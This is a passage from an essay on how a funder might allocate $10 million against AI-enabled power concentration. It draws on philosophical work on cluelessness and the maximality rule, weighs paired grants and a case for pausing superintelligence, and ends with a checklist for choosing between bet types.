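Some philosophers have a deeper worry, that we may have no idea whether a safeguard does good or harm overall. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves distinguishes two kinds of ignorance. She calls one simple cluelessness and thinks we can ignore it. For example, helping an old lady across the road could, through a long chain of accidents, lead to the birth of a dictator, but not helping her could do so just as easily, so the two possibilities cancel out when we calculate expected value.

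In complex cluelessness, we have real reasons to expect both large indirect benefits and large indirect harms, with no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that provides bed nets against malaria. Saving children's lives affects population size in ways that are hard to predict, and there are serious arguments for and against a larger population. Greaves observes that some donors respond by giving only part of what they otherwise would. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cluelessness fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

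Safeguards against power concentration seem to involve complex cluelessness. Transparency might expose a plot, but it might also start a scramble for power by leading rivals to believe that others are plotting. These effects have different causes, so there is no reason to assume they cancel out.

Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, examines what follows if a rational person holds a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Under the maximality rule, one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability assignment the evidence allows. In the running example, *g* could be anywhere from 30 to 50 percent. None of the three grants has a higher expected value than another across that whole range, so the rule permits all of them.

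The rule excludes doing nothing, because all three averages stay above zero. But suppose the evidence is also consistent with publicity starting a scramble that lowers transparency's score by 7 points in both kinds of grab. Transparency's average would then be 4.8 − 0.8 × 7 = −0.8, and the rule would no longer rank funding it above keeping the money. Mogensen raises a similar doubt about efforts to prevent human extinction, including from AI, because we have little evidence that they achieve their ultimate aims.

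Greaves outlines a sceptical answer, in which a rational person simply settles on some probabilities and acts on them, and accepts that it may be right. Mogensen does not insist on the maximality rule and is inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities, but he knows of no satisfactory theory that supports them while taking the uncertainty seriously.

Mogensen retells a puzzle from the philosopher Adam Elga that suggests a more practical answer. One bet pays $15 if a certain claim is false and loses $10 if it is true. A second bet does the reverse. Someone with no idea whether the claim is true might refuse each bet on its own, but taking both guarantees a gain of $5.

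Grants can work the same way. State supervision scores 12, −6 and 2, so it does harm if a government grab is likely enough. Splitting the budget equally between supervision and limits on state AI would score 6.5, 1.5 and 2.5, which is better in every scenario than spending nothing. The funder can keep its rule against relying on one grant to repair the damage from another. But the example shows that pairing a doubtful grant with a second one can sometimes remove the doubt about whether the money helps at all. This works only for harms the funder has thought of.

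### Halting superintelligence

All the options so far assume that AI development continues. *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* instead argues for a global moratorium on superintelligence, which would give people more time to work on the problems that would remain even if alignment were solved. These include coups, gradual disempowerment, misuse and the welfare of AI systems, and leaving any one of them unsolved could be catastrophic.

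Suppose there are six such problems, and each has an independent 70 percent chance of being solved in time. The chance of solving all six is then about 12 percent. Guaranteeing a solution to one of them would raise that to only 17 percent. If an extra decade raised each problem's chance to 90 percent, the chance of solving all six would be 53 percent.

The essay concedes that a pause would be hard to achieve and that campaigning for one might not be the most cost-effective choice. It also accepts that if AI-enabled totalitarianism were the only problem left, working on it directly might be better. The funder is in a similar situation, because its $10 million is for power concentration alone. A later post, *We won’t solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, still favours a pause but doubts whether it is achievable or would help.

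A pause could also concentrate power. *Alignment to evil* points out that governments would probably set up any shutdown and control how it ended, so authoritarians could capture whatever project came next. One commenter on the first essay supports slowing down but would put more emphasis on keeping power dispersed during the slowdown. A ban on superintelligence alone might leave enough AI in use to replace soldiers and officials.

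The payoff table can give a rough idea of what a pause campaign would have to achieve. Suppose a lasting moratorium would be worth 100 points in every scenario. The funder's money would then need to raise the chance of one by 5.4 percentage points to match what the first adviser expects from limits on state AI. If the moratorium did nothing to prevent a government grab, its average value would fall to 50 points, and the money would need to raise the chance by 10.8 percentage points. If it made a government grab easier, the required increase would be larger still.

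$10 million seems unlikely to change the chance of a global agreement by that much. The commenters' evidence is individual successes, such as one volunteer's report that a state legislator introduced an AI transparency bill at their request. A funder that also cared about the other problems on the list would have a stronger reason to support a pause. For that funder, a pause would be a hits-based bet on a cross-cutting measure, with a small chance of helping in almost every scenario.

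### A checklist

The conditions below will rarely all support the same decision. The funder should start with the last row, because if a grant could do lasting harm, that problem must be solved before the grant's average outcome matters.

| Question | Concentrated bet | Hedged portfolio | Cross-cutting measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where do the advisers' probabilities fall? | All on one side of the crossing point | On both sides of it | On both sides, with slow erosion also fairly likely |
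| Is there a minimum useful grant? | Yes, and it is more than half the budget | No, or several projects fit within the budget | The measure can use whatever money is available |
| Where would extra work change most? | Clearly in one scenario, after counting effects elsewhere | In several scenarios, but through different safeguards | In several scenarios, through the same safeguard |
| What are other funders doing? | They have confirmed that they cover the other scenarios | They have left several scenarios uncovered | They pay for specialised work but not for shared needs such as monitoring |
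| How reliable are the scores? | The leader stays ahead after a correction for lucky errors | The leader changes with small changes in the scores | The specialised scores are much less reliable than this one |
| Can plotters change their route? | No, or only slowly | Yes, and separate safeguards can cover each route | Yes, but every route needs something that this measure controls |
| What is the worst plausible result? | Mostly wasted money | Harm in one scenario that another grant reliably offsets | No serious harm in any scenario considered |
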